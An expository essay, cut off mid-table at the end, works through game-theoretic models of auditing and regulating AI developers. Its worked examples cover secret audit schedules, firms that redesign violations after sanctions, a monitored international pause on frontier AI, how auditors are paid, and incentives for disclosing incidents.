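Field evidence supports keeping schedules unpredictable. *Slippery Fish* (2021) describes a randomised trial in Chile, where researchers arranged audits of vendors selling illegal fish and sent mystery shoppers daily to monitor them. Predictable audits were less effective, and so were very frequent ones, because vendors learned to exploit loopholes. Fish vendors are very different from AI companies, but the random assignment makes this better evidence about schedules than a simulation. Frequent audits of an AI developer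 may similarly teach it which tests the auditors use.

Keeping audit dates secret also has a drawback, because a developer that has gone a long time without an audit may conclude that the auditor cannot carry one out. In the model in *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap* (2025), a firm with persistent doubts about an inspector's capacity can continue to expect little enforcement even while a functioning inspector works as hard as it can. An auditor could reduce such doubts by publishing the dates of past audits while keeping future ones secret.

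### What is missing without payoffs

In the benchmark, the auditor commits to a policy, the company commits to a way of reporting, and the simulation calculates what happens. There are no payoffs and no equilibrium, so Burnat and Davidson did not have to guess what a fine costs a company or how much it gains from reporting a better figure. If a misreport falls within the tolerance, the auditor will miss it whatever the company's motives. Other researchers can add their own behaviours and policies, and the full set of simulations runs in under a minute.

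The drawback is that the results don't show which behaviours a company would choose. Suppose each misreport is worth 1 to the company, and it pays a single penalty, F, if the auditor detects any of them. If there are four secret audits and the company fixes its plan in advance, one misreport carries a 33% risk of detection, two carry 58%, three carry 75% and eight carry 99.8%. Each additional misreport adds less risk than the one before, so the company does best to misreport in all 12 rounds if F is below 12 and in none if F is above 12. It would never choose the guessing strategy, so one of the two substitutes in the private-schedule test is irrelevant to a company with these payoffs.

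Testing whether the audits deter anyone would also require payoffs. Burnat and Davidson chose their parameters to trigger each kind of misreporting, and they don't claim that real platforms behave in these ways or at these rates. The benchmark can reveal a weakness in an audit policy, but a policy that passes has been tested against only the five behaviours they programmed.

Letting simulated firms learn from experience is a compromise between fixed behaviours and a full equilibrium. In *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (2026), an adaptive regulator with the same expected audit budget reduced consumer harm by 0.025, to 0.177 on the model's scale. The share of strategies that stayed near the edge of the rules fell only from 87% to 80%, and the use of one loophole rose slightly. Intervening when outcomes looked harmful reduced harm more than randomising the rule's boundary did. This suggests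 that unpredictability cannot replace a check on outcomes, although such a check helps only when the auditor can observe enough of the harm.

### Violations that come back in a new form

In the models so far, a misreport stays the same after it is detected. Jin, Sokol and Wagman (2026), in *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring*, study a firm that can change its violation after a sanction. The regulator first commits to a detection technology. The firm then decides whether to engage in harmful conduct and, if sanctioned, whether to pay for a redesign. The regulator must detect the modified violation from scratch, so evidence does not accumulate as it did in the example of the 20 controls.

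The model has three Markov perfect equilibria, in which strategies depend only on the current situation and remain best responses in every situation that could arise. In one, the firm complies. In another, it causes harm until the regulator recognises the violation, then stops. In the third, it redesigns after every sanction.

A simplified reconstruction of Jin and colleagues' model, with invented numbers, shows where the three outcomes come from. A violation earns the firm b per month. Each month, the regulator detects the violation with probability q. On detection, it imposes a sanction F and stops that version of the violation. Redesigning the violation costs the firm k and takes no time, and the firm values future money as much as present money.

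Each version of the violation lasts 1/q months on average, so it earns b/q and then costs F. Starting the first version is free, so the firm violates if b/q > F, or

q < b/F.

After a sanction, a new version also costs k. The firm therefore redesigns if b/q > F + k, or

q < b/(F + k).

After each sanction the firm faces the same choice, so a firm that redesigns once will always redesign. With b = 10, F = 40 and k = 60, the firm redesigns if q is below 10%, stops after one sanction if q is between 10% and 25%, and complies if q is above 25%.

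| Monthly chance of detection | Firm's response | Harmful months in the first ten years | Average number of sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Redesigns every time | 120 | 6 |
| 9% | Redesigns every time | 120 | 11 |
| 12% | Stops after one sanction | 8 | 1 |
| 30% | Complies | 0 | 0 |

Raising the chance of detection from 5% to 9% almost doubles the regulator's caseload but prevents no harm. A further increase to 12% prevents most of the harm and removes most of the regulator's work. Jin and colleagues likewise conclude that AI monitoring tools help only if the regulator invests enough to cross a threshold. Below it, more monitoring may produce congestion rather than deterrence, so a rising caseload is a poor sign of success.

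The firm can keep redesigning its violation only because sanctions are limited. With a detection chance of 5%, a sanction above 140 would end the redesigns, and one above 200 would deter the firm from violating at all. As in the one-round game, a large enough sanction could make up for weak detection, but laws cap fines and a firm cannot pay more than it owns.

### Moving the threshold

A regulator can deter more violations with a limited sanction by treating repeat offenders more harshly. *Escalation of Scrutiny* (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2018) studies the US Environmental Protection Agency, which imposes high fines on repeat air polluters and designates them high-priority violators. Cason and Gangadharan (2006) describe a scheme by the economist Winston Harrington, in which a detected violation moves a firm into a group that the regulator inspects more often. In the example above,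 a 12% chance of detection in that group would deter the firm from redesigning its violation, even if the chance of detecting its first violation had been only 5%. But this works only if the regulator can show that the redesigned violation comes from the same firm and breaks the same rule.

The simple version also assumes that the regulator learns nothing from one case that helps with the next. *Adaptive Antitrust Agency Enforcement and the Use of AI* treats the speed at which an agency learns new patterns as decisive. If the detection chance starts at 5% and rises by two percentage points after every sanction, the firm redesigns twice and stops after its third sanction, with about 45 harmful months in total. Monitoring below the threshold is much more useful here because early detections make later ones more likely.

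The time a redesign takes also matters. If each redesign takes three months and there is no harm in the meantime, raising the detection chance from 5% to 9% reduces the share of harmful months from 87% to 79%. Extra monitoring below the threshold therefore achieves nothing only in the extreme case where redesigns are instant and each new violation is as harmful and as hard to detect as the last.

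Firms can use AI too, and if it cuts the cost of a redesign from 60 to 20, the detection chance the regulator needs to stop the redesigns rises from 10% to almost 17%. Jin and colleagues also find that the regulator's threshold rises.

They also consider a regulator whose staff must review everything that its AI tool flags. Suppose the tool scans 1,000 products a month, 20 of which violate the rules, and the staff can review 14 flags. The tool flags 20% of the violations. If it also flags 1% of the innocent products, the staff can review all of the roughly 14 flags, and the detection chance is 20%. If it flags 5% of the innocent products, the staff can review only 14 of the 53 flags, and the detection chance falls to about 5%, well below the threshold of 10%. Doubling the share of violations flagged to 40% would raise the chance only to 9.8%, so the regulator would do better to cut false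 alarms.

The threshold is unknown for any real industry. A regulator would need the redesign cost to estimate it, and only the firm knows that cost. The reasoning probably applies best to conduct that software can alter easily, such as phishing and robocalls, two of the examples in the law article on antitrust. An AI developer sanctioned for weakening a safety test in one way may also find another way easily, but a developer sanctioned for running no test at all can't so easily change the form of its violation.

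### A pause between two governments

Late detection is most dangerous when a violation cannot be undone. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models an agreement between two governments to pause frontier AI development. One country is six months ahead of the other. Either could secretly resume development and gain a decisive advantage before the other finds out.

The response window is the time a country has to discover a secret advance and respond. At the start of the pause, the follower would need 12 months to catch up with a leader that had stopped. This exceeds its six-month lag because about 81% of its initial progress comes from knowledge that spreads from the leader, and less of it spreads as the gap closes. Both countries keep acquiring chips during the pause, so a secret programme that starts later runs faster. The follower's catch-up time falls to 8.6 months a year into the pause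 and 5.7 months after two years, although the visible gap between the countries has not changed.

The payoffs assume that survival is worth 1 to each country and that strategic control is worth another 4, which the countries share equally unless one of them breaks out alone. The chance of a catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Development reduces a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing reduces it by 0.2. With an 80% chance of avoiding catastrophe, a successful secret advance is therefore worth 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2. Each cell lists the leader's payoff first.

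| | Follower pauses | Follower advances |
|---|---|---|
| Leader pauses | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| Leader advances | 3.2, 0.6 | 1, 1 |

Without monitoring, each country does better to advance whatever the other does, so both race and get 1. Gan adds monitoring in the following order:

1. The leader proposes a level of monitoring, m, and the follower accepts or refuses. A refusal leads to the race.
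2. If the follower accepts, each country pays 27m.
3. Both choose at the same time whether to pause or secretly advance.
4. If only one advances, evidence of this arrives at a rate of m per month. If it arrives within the response window, the other country chooses whether to restart its own programme or keep waiting.

Restarting gives the other country 1 and waiting gives it 0.6, so it restarts. A country thinking of cheating therefore expects 1 if the evidence arrives in time and 3.2 if it doesn't. Complying gives it 2.5, which is at least as good as cheating if the chance of timely detection is at least 0.7/2.2, or 32%. For a window of w months, that chance is 1 − e^(−mw), so mw must be at least 0.383. Each country gains 1.5 from a pause compared with a race, so it will accept monitoring only if that lowers its payoff by no more than 1.5.

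| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Monitoring cost needed for deterrence | Most each country will pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 1.5 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 1.5 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 1.5 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | 1.5 |

The necessary cost reaches 1.5 at month 18.9 of the pause, when the window is 6.9 months. After that, monitoring could still deter cheating, but neither country would agree to pay for it. Halving the cost of monitoring moves this point back to month 31.8, and doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. A two-month delay between discovering an advance and restarting brings the point forward to month 10.9. If the follower has as much computing power as the leader but is still six months behind, it can catch up in 4.4 months, and no agreement is possible at the baseline cost.

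A 32% chance of detection is enough to deter a government with exactly these payoffs, but one that misjudged them and cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. A mutual race also remains an equilibrium after both countries have accepted the monitoring, so the model shows that cooperation is possible but does not predict it.

The catastrophe probabilities in the table are much milder than those in Gan's own scenario, where the risk is 2.3% with a full 36-month pause and 80% with an immediate race. With Gan's figures, a leader that discovered a secret advance would rather wait than join such a dangerous race. Its threat to restart would therefore not be credible, and no amount of monitoring would deter the follower. The threat becomes credible only after about six months of safety research, and the agreement can then last only until month 10.4. The choice of payoffs thus affects whether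 an agreement can begin as well as when it ends.

### If a secret programme could stop, hide again or fail

Gan keeps the game small with two restrictions. A country that secretly advances cannot stop or conceal its programme again, and the game ends if an advance is still undetected when the window closes. Relaxing these restrictions changes the result in different directions. The extensions calculated below are not part of the original model, but they use Gan's payoffs and baseline monitoring cost.

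Suppose a detected country could stop and rejoin the pause. The other country would be tempted to accept, because a restored pause is worth 2.5 to it and a race only 1. But a country that expects forgiveness gets 3.2 if it escapes detection and 2.5 if it doesn't, so it never does worse by cheating, and monitoring cannot deter it. If a penalty reduced the value of rejoining to 2, a 58% chance of detection would be enough to deter cheating, but reaching that chance requires a window of about 16 months, and only 12 are available. Deterrence in the model therefore depends on the countries being unable to return to the pause after a violation, even though both would want to.

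That irreversibility is dangerous if the evidence is wrong. Gan assumes that all findings are true. If there were a 10% chance, whether or not anyone was cheating, that a false finding would end the pause and start a race, each country would gain only 1.35 from the agreement. The last possible date would move from month 18.9 to about month 16. A right to stop and explain would reduce this risk but weaken deterrence.

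In the model by Jin and colleagues, allowing a country to conceal its programme again has an effect like that of redesign. Suppose the first finding leads only to a promise to stop, the country moves its programme to another hidden site without losing time, and the other country restarts after a second finding. Monitoring must then be about three times as intense to give a 32% chance of two findings within the window. That would cost each country about 2.6 at the start of the pause, more than the 1.5 it would accept. At half the baseline cost, the agreement would be possible for only about six months. Inspectors who knew where to look after the first finding might do better.

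Cooperation is easier if the game continues after a breakout that is not detected in time. If the other country then has a 20% chance of restoring an even contest, a breakout is worth 2.76 instead of 3.2, and the necessary window falls from 6.9 months to 2.9. If the chance is above 32%, a breakout is worth less than the pause, and the countries need no monitoring. This is a realistic concern because the model's payoffs assume that the other country's position is lost. In Gan's simulation, a follower that advances secretly from the first day overtakes the paused leader, but the leader restarts on schedule at month 36 and still reaches the highest capability level first, at month 39.6.

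A late breakout may still be decisive if a country can use a temporary lead to sabotage its rival or secure a military advantage. Modellers who think this is likely have a reason to keep the restriction, but those who expect the race to continue should drop it.

Gan also solves the game separately for each review date and does not model repeated renewals. Renewal could support cooperation, because a country that cheats now would lose the benefits of later agreements. Achim and Knoepfle (2024) show that a continuing relationship between an inspector and an inspected party can work this way, inducing full effort and truthful reports even when the inspector cannot commit to its future inspections. But the governments in Gan's model can foresee that the response window will become too short. If both expect the agreement to fail after month 18.9, a pause in month 12 is worth less to them than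 the fixed payoff of 2.5 implies, and the agreement could fail earlier.

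## Who hires and pays the auditor

The governments in Gan's model watch each other because each would suffer from the other's breakout. An auditor examining an AI developer usually has no such stake. The auditor in the opening example lost 4 for each skipped test it failed to detect, but a commercial auditor may lose nothing. In that case, auditing only lowers its payoff by 1, so it never audits unless someone pays it to.

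### Paying for catches or for vigilance

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both Eyes Open*, model a market of private auditors, which they call private regulators. A government licenses and pays the auditors, and every AI developer has to work with one. Each auditor first chooses whether to be good or weak. A good auditor spends 1 unit more than a weak one and catches an unsafe developer 60% of the time, while a weak auditor never catches anyone. Developers see this choice before they decide how to behave. They can be always safe, always unsafe, or safe only under a good auditor.

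The developers race in pairs for a prize. In the main example, an unsafe developer works 1.5 times as fast as a safe one but has a 60% risk of a disaster, in which case it loses the prize. If an auditor catches it, it must slow to half the safe speed, and if both rivals are caught, neither wins anything. A developer's payoffs with these values, leaving out a constant short-term profit, are roughly as follows.

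| Developer's choice | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe, weak auditor | 49 | −1 |
| Unsafe, weak auditor | 60 | 30 |
| Safe, good auditor | 49 | 39 |
| Unsafe, good auditor | 44 | 19 |

With a weak auditor, each developer does better by being unsafe whatever its rival does, although both would be better off if both were safe. Being safe becomes the better choice for each once the auditor's detection rate exceeds about 41%, as it does with a good auditor.

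The government can pay auditors in two ways. A bounty rewards them only for catching unsafe developers. A vigilant incentive pays them every time, but the government takes the money back if they let an unsafe developer through. With a payment of 1.2, an auditor's payoffs are:

| Payment and quality | Developers always safe | Developers always unsafe | Developers safe only under a good auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
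| Bounty, good auditor | −1 | −0.28 | −1 |
| Bounty, weak auditor | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Vigilant, good auditor | 0.2 | −0.57 | 0.2 |
| Vigilant, weak auditor | 1.2 | 0 | 0 |

The last column matters most because it shows how developers respond with these payoffs. Under a bounty, a good auditor deters every violation, so it catches nobody and cannot recover its costs. Auditors therefore choose to be weak. Under the vigilant incentive, a good auditor earns 0.2 and a weak one loses its payment. Any payment above 1, the extra cost of quality, is enough to make auditors choose to be good.

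The comparison is slightly biased against bounties, because a bounty of 1.2 would not cover a good auditor's costs even if every developer were unsafe. A bounty of 2 would cover them, but once developers responded to the better auditing, the good auditor would again get a payoff of −1, so the conclusion holds.

The result depends much more on whether developers can see an auditor's quality. If they can't, an auditor has no influence over their behaviour, and at a payment of 1.2 it does better by being weak under either scheme. When developers are unsafe, a bounty has to exceed 1.67 to make quality worthwhile, and a vigilant payment has to exceed 2.78. The vigilant payment has to be larger because an auditor with two unsafe clients keeps it only if it catches both. Even then, violations have to remain common enough to justify the auditor's costs, as in the two-player inspection game. The bounty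 is therefore the cheaper scheme when quality is hidden, and a government that uses vigilant incentives should publish what it knows about its auditors.

The government also has to discover the violations that auditors miss. Bova and colleagues assume that it always does. Suppose instead that it discovers them with probability u. A weak auditor then keeps its payment g with probability 1 − u, and quality pays only if

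g × u > 1.

If the government pays 1.2, it has to discover at least 83% of what a weak auditor lets through. If it discovers only a quarter, it has to pay more than 4. Vigilant incentives reduce the government's need to examine every developer itself, but it still has to find out which examinations failed, perhaps from later incidents.

### What imitation predicts

Bova and colleagues derive these results by ordinary game theory, and then ask what happens if nobody calculates a best response. Their evolutionary model has 50 auditors and 50 developers, who learn by imitation:

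1. All the auditors use one strategy, and all the developers use one strategy.
2. One auditor or developer tries something else at random.
3. The others in its group compare payoffs and tend to copy whoever is doing better, until the new strategy has taken over the group or died out.
4. The process repeats, and the modeller calculates how much time the market spends in each of the six possible combinations.

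If a single member of a group of N tries a new strategy, the chance that it takes over is

ρ = 1 / (1 + Σⱼ exp(−β × (f(1) + … + f(j)))),

where j runs from 1 to N − 1, f(k) is the new strategy's payoff advantage when k members use it, and β measures how strongly payoffs influence imitation. A strategy with no advantage takes over a group of 50 with a probability of 1/50, or 2%. With weak auditors and a β of 0.02, one unsafe developer among 49 safe ones converts the rest about 23% of the time.

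The evolutionary model predicts how often each combination of strategies occurs, including combinations that are not Nash equilibria. Under bounties, auditors end up weak and developers unsafe in both the evolutionary model and the Nash equilibrium. Under vigilant incentives, the equilibrium has only good auditors, but the evolutionary model predicts some weak ones.

The difference arises because, as long as all auditors are good, a developer that is always safe earns exactly as much as one that is safe only under a good auditor. Developers can therefore drift into being always safe. A weak auditor then earns 1.2 and a good one 0.2, so auditors cut their quality, and unsafe behaviour can spread again. An equilibrium analysis would miss the developers' slow drift, because no step in it makes a developer worse off.

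Imitation probably doesn't describe frontier developers well, though, since they have the resources to plan and may change course without waiting to see which companies prosper. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that large companies may be more forward-looking, but defend the method as a useful first approximation.

They also warn against detecting too much. A detection rate of about 60% best aligns developers' choices with what is good for society, and a higher rate deters some risks worth taking. But the basic model measures what is good for society by the developers' combined payoffs. If a disaster also harms people other than the developers, fewer risks are worth taking and the best detection rate is higher.

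### When the developer is the client

In the proposal behind the model, developers choose among the licensed auditors. The model instead matches each developer with an auditor, so developers cannot shop for a lenient one. Judging by their payoffs, they probably would if they could. A developer whose rival is safe earns 49 by being safe too and 60 by hiring a weak auditor and being unsafe. If both developers do the latter, each earns 30. Letting developers hire their auditors would therefore restart the race that good auditing was supposed to stop.

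When the client pays the auditor, the auditor also has a reason to report falsely. Suppose that a renewed contract is worth 3 to the auditor and that a critical report would end the contract. If the auditor would lose 10 when a false report is exposed, it reports honestly only when the chance of exposure is above 30%, so its honesty depends on someone else checking its work.

Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat and published the results in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Industrial plants there had to hire and pay private auditors to measure their pollution. The two-year experiment covered 473 plants. For roughly half of them, chosen at random, the researchers assigned the auditors randomly, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and sent other teams to repeat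 some of the measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors for accuracy.

Under the old system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. Auditors in the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading complied, and the plants they audited cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations. This evidence is unusually strong because it comes from real companies and shows that honest auditing changed how much they polluted as well as what auditors reported.

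The experiment does not show that changing who paid the auditors made them more honest. The researchers changed the assignment, the payment and the checking together, and the repeated measurements alone might have had that effect. Those measurements also found violations that auditors had missed, which is the government's role in the model of vigilant incentives. A second team can repeat a measurement of chimney smoke, but no comparable measurement shows whether an AI model is safe, and two competent auditors may honestly disagree. Random assignment also requires many interchangeable auditors, but only a few organisations can examine a frontier model. The experiment therefore supports the worry about client-paid auditors more strongly than it supports any particular remedy for AI.

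### Users who trust and journalists who check

Auditors and regulators may also respond to the public. Alalawi, Bova and colleagues (2026) take an evolutionary model of developers and regulators and add users who decide whether to trust an AI system. They find two ways to make regulators do their job. Governments can reward regulators that perform well, which produces some safe development and some trust if the technology is not too risky. Users can also base their trust on how effective the regulator is, which works if regulating is not too expensive.

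Users who do this need to know what regulators are doing. Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues (2025), in *Media and responsible AI governance*, therefore add a fourth group, journalists and other commentators who recommend for or against a system. Commentators can guess, or they can pay to investigate either developers or regulators, which ensures that their recommendation is right. A regulator benefits when users adopt AI, for instance through taxes on sales.

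Suppose that adoption is worth 3 to the regulator and that regulating effectively lowers its payoff by 1. These numbers are invented, but the payoffs follow the model. If commentators investigate developers and users follow their advice, users adopt every safe system and no unsafe one. With a safe developer, the regulator then gets 2 if it regulates effectively and 3 if it does nothing. With an unsafe developer, it gets −1 or 0. The regulator is better off doing nothing in both cases, so good commentators remove its reason to check developers.

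This does no harm while the journalism lasts, because a safe developer earns 3 and an unsafe one earns nothing. But safety then depends only on the commentators, and a regulator that has stopped checking may take years to rebuild its expertise.

If commentators investigate regulators instead, users adopt AI only when the regulator is effective. With a safe developer, the regulator gets 2 for doing its job and 0 for neglecting it. This scrutiny keeps the regulator working, but the developer's choice now depends on the penalty, so users are protected only if the penalty is large enough. With a penalty of 2, the developer earns 3 by being safe and 2 by being unsafe. With a penalty of 0.5, it earns more by being unsafe, and users adopt its system anyway because they trust the regulator.

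The commentators also have to want to investigate. A right recommendation earns them a reputational benefit of b, and a wrong one costs them w. If a guess is wrong with probability p, investigating pays when its cost is below

p × (b + w).

In the model, p is fixed, so commentators are just as keen to investigate when every developer is safe, which seems too optimistic. If 95% of developers are safe, a commentator who recommends every system without looking is wrong only 5% of the time. With b and w both equal to 1, an investigation is then worth at most 0.1, compared with 1 if half the developers were unsafe. Once p can change, commentators have the same problem as the inspector in the two-player game.

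Balabanova and colleagues also let language models play the game. A program called FAIRGAME turns the payoffs into written instructions, and four copies of the same model, either OpenAI's GPT-4o or Mistral Large, take the roles of user, developer, regulator and commentator. They play a single round without communicating. The researchers report finding conditions under which effective regulation and safe development emerge, both in these trials and in the evolutionary analysis.

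The trials are a weak test of the evolutionary model because its predictions come from many rounds of imitation, and players in a single round have nothing to imitate. The same language model also plays all four roles, so any tendency it has, such as cooperating, affects every player. The trials show how a language model responds to a description of the game, which may differ from how a newspaper or a ministry would behave.

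### A company further down the chain

The company that builds a general-purpose model is often not the one that turns it into, say, a medical product. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, study which of the two companies a safety rule should cover. In the simplest version of their model, the upstream developer brings the technology to a safety level of β₀, and the downstream company raises it to β₁. Safer products earn more, and the companies share the revenue:

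Upstream payoff = δrβ₁ − c₀β₀²

Downstream payoff = (1 − δ)rβ₁ − c₁(β₁ − β₀)²

Here r is the revenue per unit of safety, δ is the upstream developer's share of that revenue, and c₀ and c₁ determine the cost of safety work. A rule sets a minimum for β₀, β₁ or both.

Suppose that r is 4, the companies share revenue equally, and both cost parameters are 1. Without a rule, each company adds 1 unit of safety, and the product reaches 2. Now suppose that a regulator requires the downstream company to bring the product's safety to at least 1.6, a level it already exceeds. The rule lowers safety from 2 to 1.6, because the upstream developer can now do nothing and rely on the downstream company to meet the minimum. The upstream developer saves the cost of its own safety work and earns 3.2 instead of 3. The downstream company has to do all the work and earns only 0.64, which is still better than leaving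 the market.

| Minimum safety required | Upstream safety | Final safety | Upstream payoff | Downstream payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Downstream 1.6 | 0 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 0.64 |
| Downstream 2.2 | 0.1 | 2.2 | 4.4 | 0 |
| Upstream 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.2 | 2.96 | 3.4 |
| Upstream 1.2 and downstream 2.4 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 3.36 | 3.36 |

In this example, a downstream minimum below 1.5 has no effect, one between 1.5 and 2 reduces safety, and one above 2 increases it. With suitable minimums for both companies, safety rises and both earn more than without regulation, because each wants the other to do more and the rules commit both to doing so. The example fixes the division of revenue, but Laufer and colleagues also let the companies bargain over it, and find that weak downstream rules can reduce safety in a wide range of settings.

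Laufer and colleagues' model assumes perfect enforcement and includes no auditor or probability of detection. They describe strict penalties for breaking the rules, but in the mathematics a company cannot choose a safety level below its minimum.

In the example, the weak downstream rule backfires even without perfect enforcement. Suppose breaking the rule carries an expected penalty, equal to the fine multiplied by the chance of detection. The rule still backfires if that penalty is only 0.03, about 1% of the downstream company's original payoff. The upstream developer then does just enough safety work to make compliance worthwhile for the downstream company, and the product still ends up at 1.6.

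It matters much more for the combined rule in the last row. If the downstream minimum of 2.4 is firmly enforced, the upstream developer could ignore its own minimum, cut its safety level from 1.2 to about 0.2 and raise its payoff from 3.36 to 4.76. Preventing this takes an expected penalty of at least 1.4. With a 20% chance of detection, the fine would have to be at least 7, about twice what the developer earns by complying. The downstream company needs an expected penalty of only 0.04, because it gains little by falling short. A regulator that sets both rules should therefore spend most of its auditing effort on the upstream developer. In this example, the final product can meet its standard even when the upstream developer has broken the rule, so testing the product alone would not reveal the violation.

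### The option to stay outside

Regulation is hard to escape in both models. In the private-auditor model, the government can force every developer to take part, and in the upstream-downstream game, a company that withdraws earns nothing. In a voluntary audit scheme, however, a developer can stay out and keep selling.

Suppose membership of such a scheme is worth 15 to a developer, perhaps because cautious customers demand it, and following the rules costs 10. The auditor catches half of the members that break the rules, but also wrongly penalises 5% of honest members. With a penalty of F, an honest member gets 15 − 10 − 0.05F, a cheating member gets 15 − 0.5F, and a developer that stays out gets 0. Honest membership is the best choice only if F is between about 22 and 100. Below 22, developers join and cheat, so a long list of members doesn't prove that the scheme works. Above 100, honest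 developers stay out because they fear being penalised by mistake.

More false alarms can make it impossible to set a penalty that both deters cheating and attracts honest developers. If the auditor wrongly penalises 20% of honest members, the penalty has to be above 33 to deter cheating but below 25 to attract honest developers. An auditor in a voluntary scheme therefore has an extra reason to avoid false alarms, even if it catches fewer violations as a result.

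Membership may also become more valuable as more developers join. If membership is worth 25 times the share of the industry in the scheme, and the penalty is 40, a developer gains by joining only when more than 48% of the industry has already joined. Full membership and no membership are then both equilibria, as in the stag hunt. A higher penalty makes the scheme harder to start. With a penalty of 90, the share must exceed 58%.

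### Honest colleagues

Some schemes rely on auditors to discipline one another. In *Sealing the Audit-Runtime Gap for LLM Skills*, Shen, Feng and colleagues (2026) design one for "skills", packages of instructions and software tools that AI agents can load. At least five auditors examine each skill and vote on whether it is safe. An auditor with the highest reputation earns 1 before fees for voting with the majority and loses 2 from its deposit for voting against it. A developer can offer a bribe, but the analysis assumes the bribe is always smaller than 2.

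Shen and colleagues conclude that truthful voting is the only equilibrium, but their proof shows that it is an equilibrium without ruling out others. They consider one auditor and assume that the other 19 vote truthfully. The majority is then always right, so an auditor who lies votes against it. If the others lie, the same payments penalise truthful voting. When four members of a committee of five approve a malicious skill, the fifth loses 2 by objecting and earns 1 by agreeing, even without a bribe.

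The scheme has a partial remedy. If someone later proves that an approved skill was malicious, everyone who approved it loses another 2, and those who objected share 40% of that money. Ignoring reputation, the fifth auditor then does better to object if the chance of later proof is above 58%. For a single objector in a committee of 20, a 17% chance is enough, because the objector collects from 19 colleagues. Larger committees are therefore better protected against collusion, though this again depends on someone outside the committee discovering the failure.

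The payoffs also leave out the work of auditing. If 95% of skills are harmless and the other auditors are honest, an auditor that approves everything unread earns 0.85 on average. Reading each skill raises this to 1, so it is worthwhile only if the gain of 0.15 outweighs the effort. In the researchers' 600-round simulation, honest auditors nearly doubled their deposits, while those that usually voted wrongly lost everything. The simulation shows how an honest majority survives, but it doesn't explain how one arises, because 15 of the 20 auditors were honest by design. Frontier AI has few auditors, and if they depend on the same clients or use the same tests, they may all make the same mistakes.

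### An ecosystem in which audits find nothing

*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates far more players than a solvable game allows: six developers, an evaluator that publishes test scores, a regulator, four kinds of investor, a media outlet and 51 groups of customers, over 40 monthly rounds. Either fixed rules or language models decide what the developers, investors and regulator do. The researchers treat the results as hypotheses to investigate, not as predictions about a real market.

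Their main experiment compares public tests with private ones. When language models made the decisions, private tests reduced the gap between developers' scores and their customers' satisfaction on 10 of 13 tests, but widened it on the other three. The private tests weighted the developers' skills differently from the public ones. For example, a clinical test meant to measure mainly medical knowledge gave more credit for reasoning, which the developers were already good at. When the private tests kept the original weights, the consistent pattern disappeared. The researchers chose the weights by hand, so the result shows how secrecy could backfire but not whether it does for any real test.

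They also looked briefly at an evaluator that earns money by selling developers extra attempts and early access. The language-model and rule-based runs gave conflicting results on whether this made the market more concentrated. There were only two language-model runs, so the comparison can't show who should pay evaluators.

The simulated regulator can commission an audit, which makes a developer's research 15% less efficient for three months and imposes a minimum level of safety spending. The audit cannot block a release, and its listed effects do not include finding hidden failures. Dave and colleagues also leave out whistleblowers and problems that a developer's own testers find but that never lead to a visible incident. The simulated audit is therefore a burden that the regulator imposes in response to public information.

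When the researchers removed all incidents from the simulation, the leading developer ended with 78–82% of the market, compared with 59–74% in matching runs with incidents. Removing the regulator had small or inconsistent effects on market concentration. The simulated audits had nothing to discover, because customers, investors and the regulator learn of every incident in the month it happens, so this result doesn't show that real audits matter little.

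## Incidents that a developer may hide

In Dave and colleagues' simulation, everyone learns of an incident in the month it happens. In reality, the developer often learns of it first and decides whether to tell anyone. Economists first studied the case where no law requires disclosure, and they initially concluded that the informed party will disclose anyway.

### Why silence can give a developer away

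Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published this argument in 1981 for sellers who know more than buyers about a product's quality. Suppose that every developer has tested its model and knows its safety level, which is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. Outsiders can't see the test result. A developer's payoff is the safety level that outsiders expect its model to have.

1. If all developers stay silent, outsiders expect 0.5 from each. Every developer with a result above 0.5 then gains by disclosing it.
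2. The developers that are still silent have results between 0 and 0.5, so outsiders expect 0.25 from them. Those above 0.25 gain by disclosing.
3. The expectation falls to 0.125, more developers disclose, and this continues until only a developer with a result of exactly 0 has no reason to speak.

Economists call this process unraveling. If it worked for AI incidents, reporting laws would be unnecessary, because outsiders would assume the worst about any developer that said nothing.

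The argument works only if outsiders know that the developer has a result, care about it and understand what silence implies. The developer must also be able to withhold a result but not to falsify one. Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* also assumes that whatever a firm discloses is true, and mentions auditors as one possible reason.

For all developers to disclose, disclosure must also cost nothing. Suppose it costs 0.1, and developers with results below some level t stay silent. A developer at t is indifferent between disclosing, which gives it t − 0.1, and staying silent, which gives it t/2. So t is 0.2, and a fifth of developers stay silent. Reporting an AI incident can harm the developer, since it may invite lawsuits or show attackers a weakness.

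### When outsiders don't know whether there is evidence

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information even when releasing it would not affect their firm's future earnings. He answered that outsiders may not know whether the manager has any information. Similarly, a silent developer may have a bad result or no result, and it can't easily prove that it has none.

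Suppose that a share q of developers have a result, and that those with a result below t stay silent. The silent developers then consist of two groups. A share 1 − q of all developers have no result, and their average safety is ½. A share qt are hiding a result, and their average safety is t/2. Outsiders therefore expect a silent developer's safety to be

[(1 − q) × ½ + qt × t/2] / (1 − q + qt).

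A developer with a result of exactly t is indifferent between disclosing it and staying silent, so this expression must equal t. Multiplying out gives

qt² + 2(1 − q)t − (1 − q) = 0,

and the positive solution is

t = √(1 − q) / (1 + √(1 − q)).

| Developers with a result | Those with a result stay silent below | Silent developers, as a share of all | Share of silent developers that are hiding something |
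|---|---|---|---|
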